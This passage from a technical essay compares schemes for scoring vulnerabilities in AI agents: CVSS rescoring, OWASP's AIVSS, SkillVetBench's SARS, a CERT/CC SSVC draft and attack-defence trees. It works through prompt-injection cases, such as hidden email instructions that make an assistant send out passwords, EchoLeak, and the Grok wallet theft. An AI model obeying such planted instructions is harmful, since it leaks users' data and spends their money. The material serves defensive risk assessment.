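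In the same section, however, FIRST considers a local program that an attacker tricks into sending sensitive data to an outside server, and it counts the attack as Network because the theft needs a network connection. The hidden instruction in B sends passwords to an outside address, so this reasoning supports Network wherever the assessor draws the boundary. Microsoft and the NVD both rated EchoLeak, which also arrived by email, as a network attack.

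The choice changes some scores much more than others.

| Deployment | Network | Local |
|---|---|---|
| A: chat window, with a misleading reply as a low loss | 5.1 (102201: 5.3 less 0.24) | 4.6 (102201: 5.3 less 0.73) |
| B: email assistant | 8.7 | 6.9 (101200: 7.2 less 0.26) |
| C: coding agent | 9.4 | 9.3 (100100: 9.4 less 0.12) |
| D: purchasing agent | 8.7 | 6.9 (101200: 7.2 less 0.26) |

B and D fall from High to Medium because the top level of class 1 is only for attacks that work over a network without privileges or user interaction. C is already at the second level because it involves user interaction by the developer, so changing its attack vector makes almost no difference.

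Network is the more sensible value for B and D if they fetch mail and web pages themselves. C is harder to classify, because the developer imports the malicious project by hand but the stolen credentials leave over a network. FIRST doesn't say which section should take priority in such a case, but the choice changes C's score by only 0.1.

### Supplemental metrics

Some of what the score leaves out can go in the six supplemental metrics. The supplier may fill them in, and the customer decides how to act on them, but they don't change the score. They could describe A to D as follows.

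| Metric | A: chat window | B: email assistant | C: coding agent | D: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: could someone suffer a major injury? | Negligible in ordinary office use | Negligible | Negligible, unless its code controls dangerous machinery | Negligible, unless it buys something like medicine |
| Automatable: can an attacker automate the attack on many targets? | No; each user must paste the document | Yes, by mass email | No; each developer must import the project | Yes, if it accepts invoices by email |
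| Recovery: does the service recover? | Automatic | Automatic | User; someone must restore the machine | Automatic |
| Value Density: how much does one attack gain? | Diffuse (little) | Diffuse for one mailbox | Concentrated (a lot), if it reaches important internal systems | Depends on the spending limit |
| Response Effort: how hard is the quickest response? | Low; warn users | Moderate; disable sending | Moderate; remove access to internal systems | Low; turn on approval for payments |
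| Provider Urgency: how urgent does the supplier think it is? | Green (reduced) | Amber (moderate) | Red (highest) | Red |

The Automatable metric captures a difference between B and C. An attack on C does more damage, but an attack on B is easier to repeat, because an attacker could send the same email to a million assistants in the time it takes to persuade one developer to import a project. The "yes" for B is debatable, because FIRST requires that attackers can reliably automate the whole attack, and a model may ignore most hidden instructions.

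Recovery is less helpful than its name suggests because it only describes whether a service works again after an attack. B and D get the best value, since the email assistant keeps running after leaking the mailbox and the purchasing agent can place its next order after paying a criminal.

For Value Density, FIRST's examples are a single email program for diffuse value and a central email server for concentrated value. An assistant with access to every employee's mail would be closer to the server. A supplier can also show the difference between a $100 and a $5 million spending limit better with this metric than with the base score, though the metric has only two values.

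FIRST thinks the last supplier before the customer is best placed to set Provider Urgency. For B, that is usually the company that sells the email assistant, which knows whether the product reads mail automatically. FIRST advises customers in its consumer guide not to rely on this metric alone, since a supplier may mark a flaw as having no urgency only because it no longer supports the product.

### Whether users complete the score

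The practical objection to rescoring, which Assured raised, is that few organisations keep their environmental metrics up to date. FIRST itself gives this some support in its consumer guide, where it calls the value of extending a score "often overlooked" and makes environmental metrics the last stage of its maturity model, after threat information.

The main reason for this order is the effort involved. An organisation can download threat information, often free, but FIRST says there are few if any outside sources for the modified base metrics. Staff have to collect that data themselves and maintain an equipment database, which FIRST has found is usually far from complete. An organisation with tens of thousands of systems can't rescore each vulnerability by hand. The calculation itself is easy, because the NVD's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator* lets anyone enter different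 values and see the new score.

In its consumer guide, FIRST describes scores that have environmental metrics but no threat metrics when it notes that environmental enhancement "by itself is rare". The note therefore doesn't show how many organisations use both.

FIRST's CVSS user guide reports significant gains in efficiency from using environmental metrics in practice. FIRST also says that central banks require banks to record the confidentiality, integrity and availability needs of their systems, so banks should already have the data for the CVSS security requirements. An organisation can apply some changes in bulk, for instance to every machine behind the same firewall. The guide describes a scan of 100 servers in which software combines the results with an equipment database to produce the adapted scores.

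None of this has been measured. The people reporting gains helped write the guide, and Assured's doubt is an impression. Many organisations probably have some of the data for conventional equipment but don't use it in their scores.

A company would have to add details about its AI agents to the equipment records that FIRST recommends before software could rescore those agents. The records cover firewalls, encryption, account settings and similar protections, but not whether an agent reads mail from strangers, which tools it can use, or whether anyone approves its payments.

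But agents may be easier to rescore than servers in one respect. Flaws that let an attacker steer a model tend to have the same consequences in a given product, because the attacker gets the same tools each time. The owner of B could write down one set of modified losses and reuse it for the next hidden-instruction flaw, changing only the details of how the attack works. That wouldn't help with a framework flaw, which might give an attacker control of the server without involving the model.

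The objection is strongest when the supplier publishes a low score and expects owners to raise it, because the purchasing agent would stay at 5.1 until its owner investigated a flaw that doesn't look urgent. While so few organisations are known to complete their scores, a supplier who relies on customers to do so should publish a high initial score.

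## The case for adding agent capabilities to the score

An owner who rescores an agent with CVSS has to fit its tools, memory and ability to act without approval into metrics that FIRST designed for conventional software. AIVSS, OWASP's draft scoring system, instead has the rater keep the CVSS score for the technical flaw and add a supplement for what the agent can do. The project's leader, Ken Huang, announced the current draft on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The security vendor Spektion describes AIVSS as early-stage and still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

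### Why capabilities might multiply harm

OWASP calls agent capabilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP would therefore raise the agent's rating from High to Critical.

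OWASP gives three reasons for the difference. Agents can combine several vulnerabilities to reach a goal, they turn written instructions into actions on other systems, and their behaviour varies, so a flaw may cause harm only some of the time. The last reason is weaker than the others, because a model that behaves unpredictably may also fail to follow the attacker's instructions.

There is some evidence that capabilities matter in practice. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes a separate OWASP list of risks in applications that use language models, with rankings based 75% on practitioners' votes and 25% on data from 6,639 incidents. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system too much power to act on its own, rose to third place because the votes and the data both pointed to agents as where damage was occurring. This supports rating capabilities, though it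 can't show how many points each one should add.

Supporters also like the link to CVSS. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* argues that security teams are already overloaded and shouldn't have to learn a new language for AI. (Lakera sells AI security products, and one of AIVSS's founding members works there.) AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, but OWASP warns that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. A team that sorted both into one queue would tend to put agents' flaws first just because AIVSS adds points.

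Like a set of modified CVSS losses, a description of an agent's capabilities could save work because the owner can reuse it for each new flaw.

### The ten factors

The assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
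| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for searches and answers | Natural language directly drives tools and planning |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Behaves the same way each time | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
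| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example for one tool | Can take on different roles or cross between customers' environments |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
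| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can alter its tools, or write and run code |

The autonomy, tools, persistence and multi-agent factors correspond roughly to approval, reach, memory and links, each of which changed the harm from the hidden instruction in deployments A to D. None of the factors covers how much money an agent can spend or whether anyone can undo its actions.

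### The formulas

The assessor adds the ten values to get a factor sum between 0 and 10, then makes two calculations:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first calculation raises the CVSS score by a share of the gap between that score and 10. If an agent has half of the possible points, the score rises by about half of the gap.

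The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The default is 0.97. OWASP argues that when the target is an agent, the step from a demonstration to a real attack is tiny, because an attacker can often reuse the text of a prompt injection and other AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into an exploit.

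The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones tested under realistic conditions. The default is 1. The CVSS score has to come from version 4.0.

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, described the score in an earlier draft as an average that included the CVSS base score. Such an average can fall below the CVSS score if the agent has few capabilities, whereas the uplift in version 0.8 can only add to it.

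To see how the current formulas work, suppose the chat window (A) and the coding agent (C) share a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1. OWASP gives this score to an attack that gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until its answers become inaccurate. Suppose also that someone has published a demonstration and neither product has safeguards.

| | A: chat window | C: coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Factors at 1 | Non-determinism | Autonomy, tools, language, context, non-determinism, self-modification |
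| Factors at 0.5 | Language, opacity, persistence | Opacity, persistence, identity, multi-agent |
| Factor sum | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Uplift | 7.9 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 1.92 | 7.9 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 6.13 |
| Score | 4.0 (Medium) | 8.2 (High) |

The two products get very different ratings even though neither owner has changed the CVSS score. A's rating is less meaningful than C's because OWASP designed AIVSS for systems that act through tools, and A has no tools. A's owner could reasonably leave the score at 2.1.

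### Advice to constrain the agent

C's uplift is almost three times its CVSS score. When the uplift is this much larger, OWASP advises owners to constrain the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. They could restrict its tools, shorten its memory, or have people supervise it more closely. The table shows how several changes would affect C's score.

| Change to the coding agent | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
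|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Repair the flaw completely | 0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Require approval for every action | 2.1 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Restrict it to a short list of tools | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Give it one fixed account | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Approval, restricted tools and a fixed account | 2.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

This is good advice for prompt injection, because no developer can fully repair the model. The project leads of OWASP's list for language models, quoted in Help Net Security, similarly recommend designing the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model.

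The reasoning behind the advice is less convincing. OWASP says that patching alone won't materially reduce the AIVSS risk in these cases, but that is a result of the formula, which still gives 7.8 in the second row when there is no flaw left to exploit. For a framework flaw such as the one in Llama Stack, a patch can remove the danger altogether, and an owner who restricted the agent's tools first would leave the server open to attack in the meantime.

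The order of the other rows is also doubtful. Requiring approval for every action lowers the score twice as much as restricting the tools, and exactly as much as removing all of them, so AIVSS, like CVSS, tends to overrate approval steps.

### Very low and very high CVSS scores

At the default threat multiplier, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 can reach 9.7 (Critical) in an agent with all ten capabilities. This could happen in ordinary use, because FIRST's rule for libraries gives a flaw a score of 0 in a product that never calls the faulty function. The coding agent would still get 7.8 for that flaw, even though nobody could exploit it there.

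OWASP's examples suggest a partial solution. In one, an attacker plants malicious code in a software library that an agent uses, and the assessor sets the language and context factors to 0 because the attack doesn't involve them. If factors count only when they contribute to the harm, an unreachable flaw should have a factor sum of 0, and its score should stay at 0. But OWASP defines the factors by what the agent can do, regardless of the flaw. An assessor who followed the example would also have to review all ten factors for every flaw, which would remove most of the saving in work.

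At the other end of the scale, a CVSS score of 9.4 can gain at most 0.58. OWASP's example of tool misuse has the same CVSS vector as the coding agent after its owner rescored it. With a factor sum of 9.0, the score rises from 9.4 to 9.9, and OWASP advises against treating differences within a severity band as meaningful.

The supplement therefore distinguishes between deployments only if the CVSS score starts fairly low. If a supplier follows the worst-case rule and publishes 9.3 for the hidden-instruction flaw, AIVSS gives the chat window 9.5 and the coding agent 9.8, using the same factor sums as before. Both are Critical, and the chat window's owner is worse off because 9.5 is even higher than the supplier's score.

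OWASP's ten worked examples show the same compression. All use the default multipliers.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
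| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS puts three of these in Critical, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. High scores are expected because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, but with seven flaws in Critical, a security team would find it harder to decide which to fix first. Here the uplift only breaks the tie at the top and moves cascading failures above identity impersonation, although OWASP expects it to reorder flaws significantly.

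### Safeguards

If the company in the tool misuse example added safeguards, its score would fall from 9.9 to 8.2 with partial safeguards or 6.6 with strong ones. Both are below the CVSS score of 9.4, which OWASP describes as the baseline risk floor, so the term "floor" is misleading. The drop below the base score isn't wrong in itself, since CVSS also lets users lower a score to reflect their protections.

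The larger problem is that the mitigation factor scales the whole score regardless of what the safeguards protect. No flaw can score above 6.7 with strong safeguards or above 8.3 with partial ones. A flaw in an agent that controls a company's bank account would therefore be rated Medium at most if the agent's safeguards had been validated. Strong safeguards also can't bring a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 below 6.3, even if they disconnect the vulnerable component.

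An owner could also count one safeguard more than once. Requiring approval for every action lowers C's autonomy factor to 0 and its score from 8.2 to 7.5. If the owner also claimed the approval step as a partial mitigation, the score would fall to 6.2. The owner could count the same step a third time by starting from a CVSS value rescored with user interaction changed to Active.

OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor" that it will adjust once organisations report how well their safeguards work, though it has no such data yet. It argues for a lower limit on the grounds that no safeguard can anticipate everything an agent might do. That is a fair reason to limit the reduction in the uplift but a poor one for limiting it in the CVSS part, because a firewall may well block an ordinary software flaw completely.

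### Equal weights and double counting

All ten factors carry the same weight. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, a full point on any factor adds 0.77 to the result, whether the point is for being able to control a company's cloud systems or merely for varying answers. A purchasing agent's spending limit could affect only the tools factor, where having a powerful payment tool instead of a tightly limited one raises the result by 0.4.

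The goal manipulation example shows the effect of equal weights. The assistant in it has no relevant tools and does nothing worse than give inaccurate answers, much like a chatbot with long-term memory. It still scores 7.1 (High) because it gets full marks for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification.

The mark of 1 for self-modification is also hard to justify. The assessor gives it because the attacker's conversation changes the assistant's goal, but under OWASP's definitions, only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, qualify for a 1. With 0.5, the example scores 6.7 and drops to Medium.

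OWASP's own material suggests that some factors matter more than others. It lists the most important ones for each kind of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use this list. In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors to the project, who ranked access control violations as the most severe risk. It concluded that perceived severity depends mainly on autonomy, limits on authority and connections to real-world systems. This seems a good reason to give those factors extra weight.

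The score double-counts tools as well as safeguards. OWASP tells assessors to rate CVSS's subsequent-system losses according to everything the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then add points for much the same thing. In the tool misuse example, access to internal development tools justifies both high losses in subsequent systems and a tools value of 1.

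In that case, the tools factor adds less than 0.06 to a score of 9.4. The effect is larger in the middle of the scale. In the example of cascading failures, the multi-agent factor adds 0.28 to a CVSS score that already includes the damage to other agents.

OWASP claims little precision for AIVSS scores. It describes them as ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them, and tells users not to average them. It also invites proposals for different weights and is working on an SSVC decision table for agents, to be used alongside the scores.

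These cautions help people interpret the result, but they don't justify the calculation. Subtracting a CVSS score from 10 and multiplying the remainder only makes sense if distances on the CVSS scale are meaningful. Relying on severity bands also makes their boundaries more important. In the goal manipulation example, half a point for self-modification was enough to move the score into a different band.

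### A separate score for agent risk

An alternative is to rate agent risk separately and show it next to the CVSS score. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, add-ons that extend what an agent can do through written instructions, often with scripts. A language model reads each skill without running it, then fills in a CVSS 4.0 vector, gives a verdict (benign, suspicious or malicious) and rates five dimensions of agent risk from 0 to 3.

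| Dimension | Weight | Lowest level (0) | Highest level (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | 2 | No free text affects what the skill does | A user's text goes straight into the instructions |
| Data gravity | 1.5 | Public data | Health records, private keys or payment details |
| Action irreversibility | 1.5 | Only reads | Deletes data, sends messages or makes payments |
| Blast radius | 2 | One user's own resources | External systems and other organisations |
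| Chain amplification | 2 | No extra danger when combined with other skills | Helps an attacker steal data, spread or persist |

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) is the weighted total divided by 2.7, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a skill that deletes emails on request might get 3 for instruction fidelity risk, 2 for data gravity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chain amplification. The weighted total is 19.5, so the score is 7.2 (High).

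Data gravity and irreversibility have lower weights because they overlap with the losses CVSS already rates. SARS also records whether anyone can undo an action, which AIVSS does not. But SARS rates a skill before anyone has installed it, so the judge can't know a particular owner's approval steps or spending limit.

Hossain and colleagues keep the scores separate because CVSS measures how exploitable and damaging a skill is as code, while SARS measures how dangerous it is as part of an agent. A combined score would hide the cases where the two differ. The researchers point particularly to malicious skills that expose data or bring in unsafe dependencies, which get low CVSS scores because the danger is in their instructions. The table gives the average CVSS score for each category and the SARS calculated from its average ratings.

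| Category | CVSS | SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| No issue | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Data exposure and supply chain risks both average 5.1 under CVSS, which is Medium on the paper's own scale, although the paper describes them as low under CVSS and high under SARS. SARS gives higher scores throughout but ranks the categories in almost the same order as CVSS, so on these averages it adds less information than the authors suggest. Individual skills may differ more than the averages do.

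The scores differ in the other direction on the project's public leaderboard, which held 1,299 evaluations in May 2026. CVSS rated 164 of them High or Critical, compared with 48 for SARS. A skill can get a high CVSS score for the damage its code could do, while a high SARS score requires several dimensions to be high at once. One skill that controls a Windows desktop scored 10.0 on CVSS and 8.0 on SARS.

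Part of this difference may come from the method. The judge's instructions fix the attack vector at Network and the attack complexity at Low for every skill, which pushes CVSS scores up. The same model also produces both scores from a single prompt, so if it misreads a skill, both will probably be wrong.

The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. On a test set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% across four models, and the average SARS ranged from 1.7 to 5.6. The authors recommend combining several judges. They also report that their system caught every malicious skill with no false alarms, but they give its precision as 0.96, which would imply about three.

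Showing two scores leaves the security team to decide which to act on. The leaderboard also gives each skill an overall risk label, and Hossain and colleagues expect reviewers to start with that label and suggest filtering by it. Only 57 evaluations have an overall label of High or Critical, so a reviewer who filters for those labels would miss at least 107 evaluations that CVSS rated High or Critical.

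## The case for choosing a response instead of a score

Whether a flaw has one score or two, someone still has to decide how to respond and how soon. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an assessor answers a few questions about the flaw and looks up the answers in a table. The table gives a level of urgency, such as acting during the next scheduled maintenance, without any numerical scoring.

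### The objection to scores

SSVC comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC. The institute's researchers criticised CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, they argued that too many organisations use base scores to judge their own risk. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues proposed SSVC as an alternative in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019) and returned to the subject in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021).

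One objection to scores is that they involve arithmetic on ordered categories. Version 3.1 of CVSS multiplies the exploitability subscore by 0.85 if an attacker needs no privileges, 0.62 for low privileges and 0.27 for high ones. Nobody has measured the distances between these privilege levels, although everyone agrees on their order. The objection applies less to version 4.0, which replaced the weights with an expert ranking but still averages steps between categories.

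A severity score can look more precise than it is. Spring and colleagues give the example of a score of 8.9 in CVSS 3.0, whose designers intended scores to be accurate to within half a point. If the errors follow a bell curve, the flaw has about a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. A company with different deadlines for the two bands can't tell which deadline applies.

The other objection is that knowing a flaw's severity doesn't settle what to do about it. "Decisions are not numbers," Spring and colleagues write, and the CVSS standard gives no clear advice on turning numbers into decisions. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies makes the same complaint in *Blueprint*, its guidance on SSVC. Spring and colleagues also wanted the user's circumstances to be a main input, whereas CVSS leaves them to optional metrics. They wanted reasoning that a competent non-expert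 could follow, which ruled out most machine learning.

SSVC has four responses, which mean different things to the people who develop a fix and the people who apply it.

| Response | Developer of the fix | Organisation that uses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Does no work on it at present | Does nothing at present |
| Scheduled | Develops a fix with its normal resources | Acts during regular maintenance |
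| Out-of-cycle (originally "out-of-band") | Takes resources away from other projects | Acts at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary |
| Immediate | Releases a fix as fast as possible, using all available resources | Puts everything into the response, pausing normal operations if necessary |

One company can have both roles. Spring and colleagues point out that the maker of an Android app develops the app but only applies changes to Android itself. Similarly, the company that sells the email assistant (B) develops the assistant but only applies changes to its foundation model. When there is no patch, acting can also mean adding a safeguard or shutting down a service, and these options suit prompt injection.

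The 2019 paper presented the tables as a hypothesis that needed testing. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) followed it with version 2.0 of SSVC, and CISA has its own version. Technical impact, which CISA's entry for Llama Stack lists as "total", is one of the SSVC inputs.

### A draft table for agents

CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft SSVC table for AI agents. It shares its name with OWASP's scoring system, and its agent levels draw on nine of OWASP's ten factors, but it produces no score. Allen Householder, one of SSVC's authors, proposed adding the table to SSVC in *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (2025). In January 2026 the draft's introduction still consisted of "AIVSS is... TODO WRITE ME", and in June 2026 the proposal was still labeled "WIP" (work in progress).

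The table has three inputs:

- Exploitation is "none", "public proof of concept" or "active". A flaw with a well-known method of attack counts as having a public proof of concept, and "active" requires credible evidence of real attacks.
- Agent level is "copilot" (heavily constrained, under human oversight and unable to execute code), "specialist" (significant autonomy and powerful tools within one domain) or "prime mover" (broad autonomy, including the ability to direct other systems and modify its own logic).
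- Systemic impact is "contained" (for instance, one user's data), "significant" (a major business function, a critical internal system or a moderate financial loss) or "critical" (a threat to the organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure).

These are the responses for all 27 combinations.

| Agent level | Systemic impact | No known exploit | Public proof of concept | Active attacks |
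|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
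| Prime mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

### A to D in the table

Suppose a researcher has published a demonstration of the hidden-instruction flaw, so exploitation is rated "public proof of concept" for all four deployments. B, C and D act without approval.

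| Deployment | Agent level | Systemic impact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chat window | Copilot; it has no tools and the user reads every reply | Contained; it may mislead one user | Scheduled |
| B: email assistant | Specialist; it sends mail by itself but does little else | Contained; it exposes one employee's mailbox | Scheduled |
| C: coding agent | Specialist; it has powerful tools for software development | Significant; it can reach important internal systems | Out-of-cycle |
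| D: purchasing agent | Specialist; it spends money by itself but only on purchases | Significant; it could cause a moderate financial loss | Out-of-cycle |

B's impact is debatable. The draft counts a single user's data as contained but also calls the effect on the business negligible, which would hardly be true of a finance director's mailbox. If the owner chooses "significant" instead, the response becomes out-of-cycle.

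D's owner can take the spending limit into account directly, which CVSS doesn't allow. With a $100 limit, the impact is contained and the response is scheduled. Once the possible loss is significant, the response for a specialist is out-of-cycle, and it stays out-of-cycle even if the owner raises the limit so high that a theft could bankrupt the company.

Like the score of 8.9, the response can hide doubt, because an owner who can't decide whether a loss would be negligible or moderate still has to pick one.

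In the proof-of-concept column, context can change the response from "scheduled", for a copilot with contained impact, to "immediate", for a prime mover with critical impact. But the agent level sometimes has no effect in that column, since a copilot and a specialist with critical impact both get "out-of-cycle". A chat window that nurses rely on for doses would therefore get the same response as an agent that changed prescriptions by itself, even though a nurse might notice a wrong dose in the chat window's summary.

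News of real attacks would raise the response for all four deployments, to out-of-cycle for A and B and to immediate for C and D. But the assessor has to decide what counts as an attack on the same vulnerability. Someone who treats all prompt injection as one vulnerability might choose "active" permanently because of thefts such as the one from Grok's wallet. Six of the nine combinations under "active" give immediate, so the table would then do little to separate urgent cases from the rest.

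At the other end, only one combination leads to "defer", and it applies only if nobody has published a method of attack. Methods of prompt injection are well known, so the owner of a chat window will always have to schedule some response, even if the worst result is a bad summary.

### How the draft sets the agent level

An owner can choose the agent level directly from the definitions, but CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends deriving it from three smaller judgements: how much power the agent has to act, how far its surroundings influence it, and how predictable it is. These judgements summarise twelve factors. A single table covering all twelve, with three values for each, would need more than 500,000 rows.

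The owner makes this assessment for the whole system and repeats it periodically, for instance after a major update. Evaluating a new flaw then requires only the other two inputs.

The two ways of setting the level can disagree. Suppose D's owner requires approval for every payment and D can't execute code. By the definitions, D is now a copilot, and with significant impact the response drops to scheduled. Under the recommended method, even an agent with constrained power is a specialist if it is connected to its surroundings and somewhat uncertain in its behaviour, so D's response would stay at out-of-cycle.

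In *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, Householder lists plans to remove three factors, including opacity, and to add the right to execute code. He also asks whether access to critical systems is a new factor or another name for systemic impact. If it becomes a separate factor, D's access to the company's money could count twice, much as an agent's tools do in AIVSS.

### Rating a whole attack path

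Scores and SSVC tables usually assess one flaw at a time, but the theft from Grok's wallet also required a membership pass, a public reply and a second agent that trusted the reply. An assessor could instead rate the whole path from the attacker's first step to the damage.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, tried this in March 2026 on the design of a healthcare assistant. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and calls outside tools. They considered three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them. For each goal they drew an attack-defence tree, a diagram of the steps that lead to the goal and the defences that could hinder each step. They scored a path as follows:

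1. Match each step to a similar known vulnerability and use its exploitability subscore from CVSS 3.1, which can be at most 3.9.
2. Where the attacker can choose between steps, take the easiest.
3. Where the attacker must complete several steps, take the hardest.
4. Add the damage once, at the goal.

In prompt injection, the attacker first takes control of the channel that carries prompts, for example by hijacking a user's computer, and then injects an instruction. Both stages have an exploitability of 3.89, so the whole path does too. A high loss of integrity adds 3.60, and the total rounds up to 7.5.

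Thirteen of the 15 attack paths scored 7.5, so the scores hardly help to decide which attacks matter most. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering largely to their assumptions that most attacks work easily over a network and that each goal involves one kind of high loss. They consider the method more useful for comparing defences, which they also rated for cost from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

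| Defence against prompt injection | Path score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' machines | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect every way into the prompt channel | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add guardrails that clean and separate prompts | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect every way in, and have a person approve high-impact actions | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Adding approval to a protected channel doesn't lower the score, because the method rates a path by its hardest stage. This can stop a company paying for a defence that adds little, although Nagaraja and Bahsi still see approval as a last resort where patients could be hurt. Two hard stages are presumably harder to get through than one, but the score doesn't reflect that.

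A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker has to take over the prompt channel first. In EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. Protecting accounts and machines would do little against that kind of attack, so the 5.3 is probably too optimistic for a product like B. The study also analysed a design on paper and did not check the scores by attacking a working system.

Taking the easiest or hardest step only requires ranking the steps, so it avoids the objection to arithmetic on categories. The objection still applies to the subscores, because they come from the CVSS 3.1 formula. An assessor could keep the trees and drop the numbers. A path's goal would indicate the systemic impact to use in an SSVC table, and the tree would show where a defence could break the path.

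### What a company loses without a number

A buyer comparing two email assistants can look up the base scores of their known flaws. The buyer can't look up SSVC responses in the same way, because they depend partly on the buyer's own circumstances. Suppliers could publish the inputs they know, such as whether anyone has exploited a flaw, and let the buyer assess the systemic impact. Buyers may lose less than it seems by giving up base scores, since the scores for Llama Stack and its copies differed partly because the scorers made different assumptions.

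Contracts are harder to manage without scores. The payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. Both sides can check a published score against that threshold. A response such as "out-of-cycle" has no fixed number of days, and a customer who chose the response could label every flaw "immediate". A contract could attach a deadline to each response, but the parties would also have to agree on the agent level and on who judges the impact.

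Automated sorting is less of a problem, because software can sort four words as easily as numbers. The calculator for CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* exports its results in JSON, which other programs can read. Ties are harder to deal with. Five of the nine proof-of-concept combinations in the agent table give out-of-cycle, so a team with hundreds of flaws might find most of them in one group. It could use CVSS scores to order the flaws within each group, but that would bring back the numbers SSVC was meant to replace.

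An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, breaks ties without arithmetic. It sorts flaws first by whether an assessor has confirmed a related risk factor in the agent, then by CVSS severity band. A Medium flaw in an agent with a confirmed risk factor therefore comes before a Critical flaw in an agent that nobody has assessed, and a team working down the list might reach the Critical flaw too late.

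## Recording which products contain which model

A company can't rescore a flaw in a component it doesn't know it has. When attackers began exploiting Log4j, many owners first had to find out whether their programs contained the library. A company that buys the email assistant (B) may not know which foundation model it contains, because the seller may never have named the model.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside other components. When a researcher reports a flaw, an owner who has SBOMs for their products can search them instead of asking every supplier. A complete SBOM also lets the owner rule out a product, since a flaw in a component that isn't listed shouldn't affect it.

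### What an AI BOM adds

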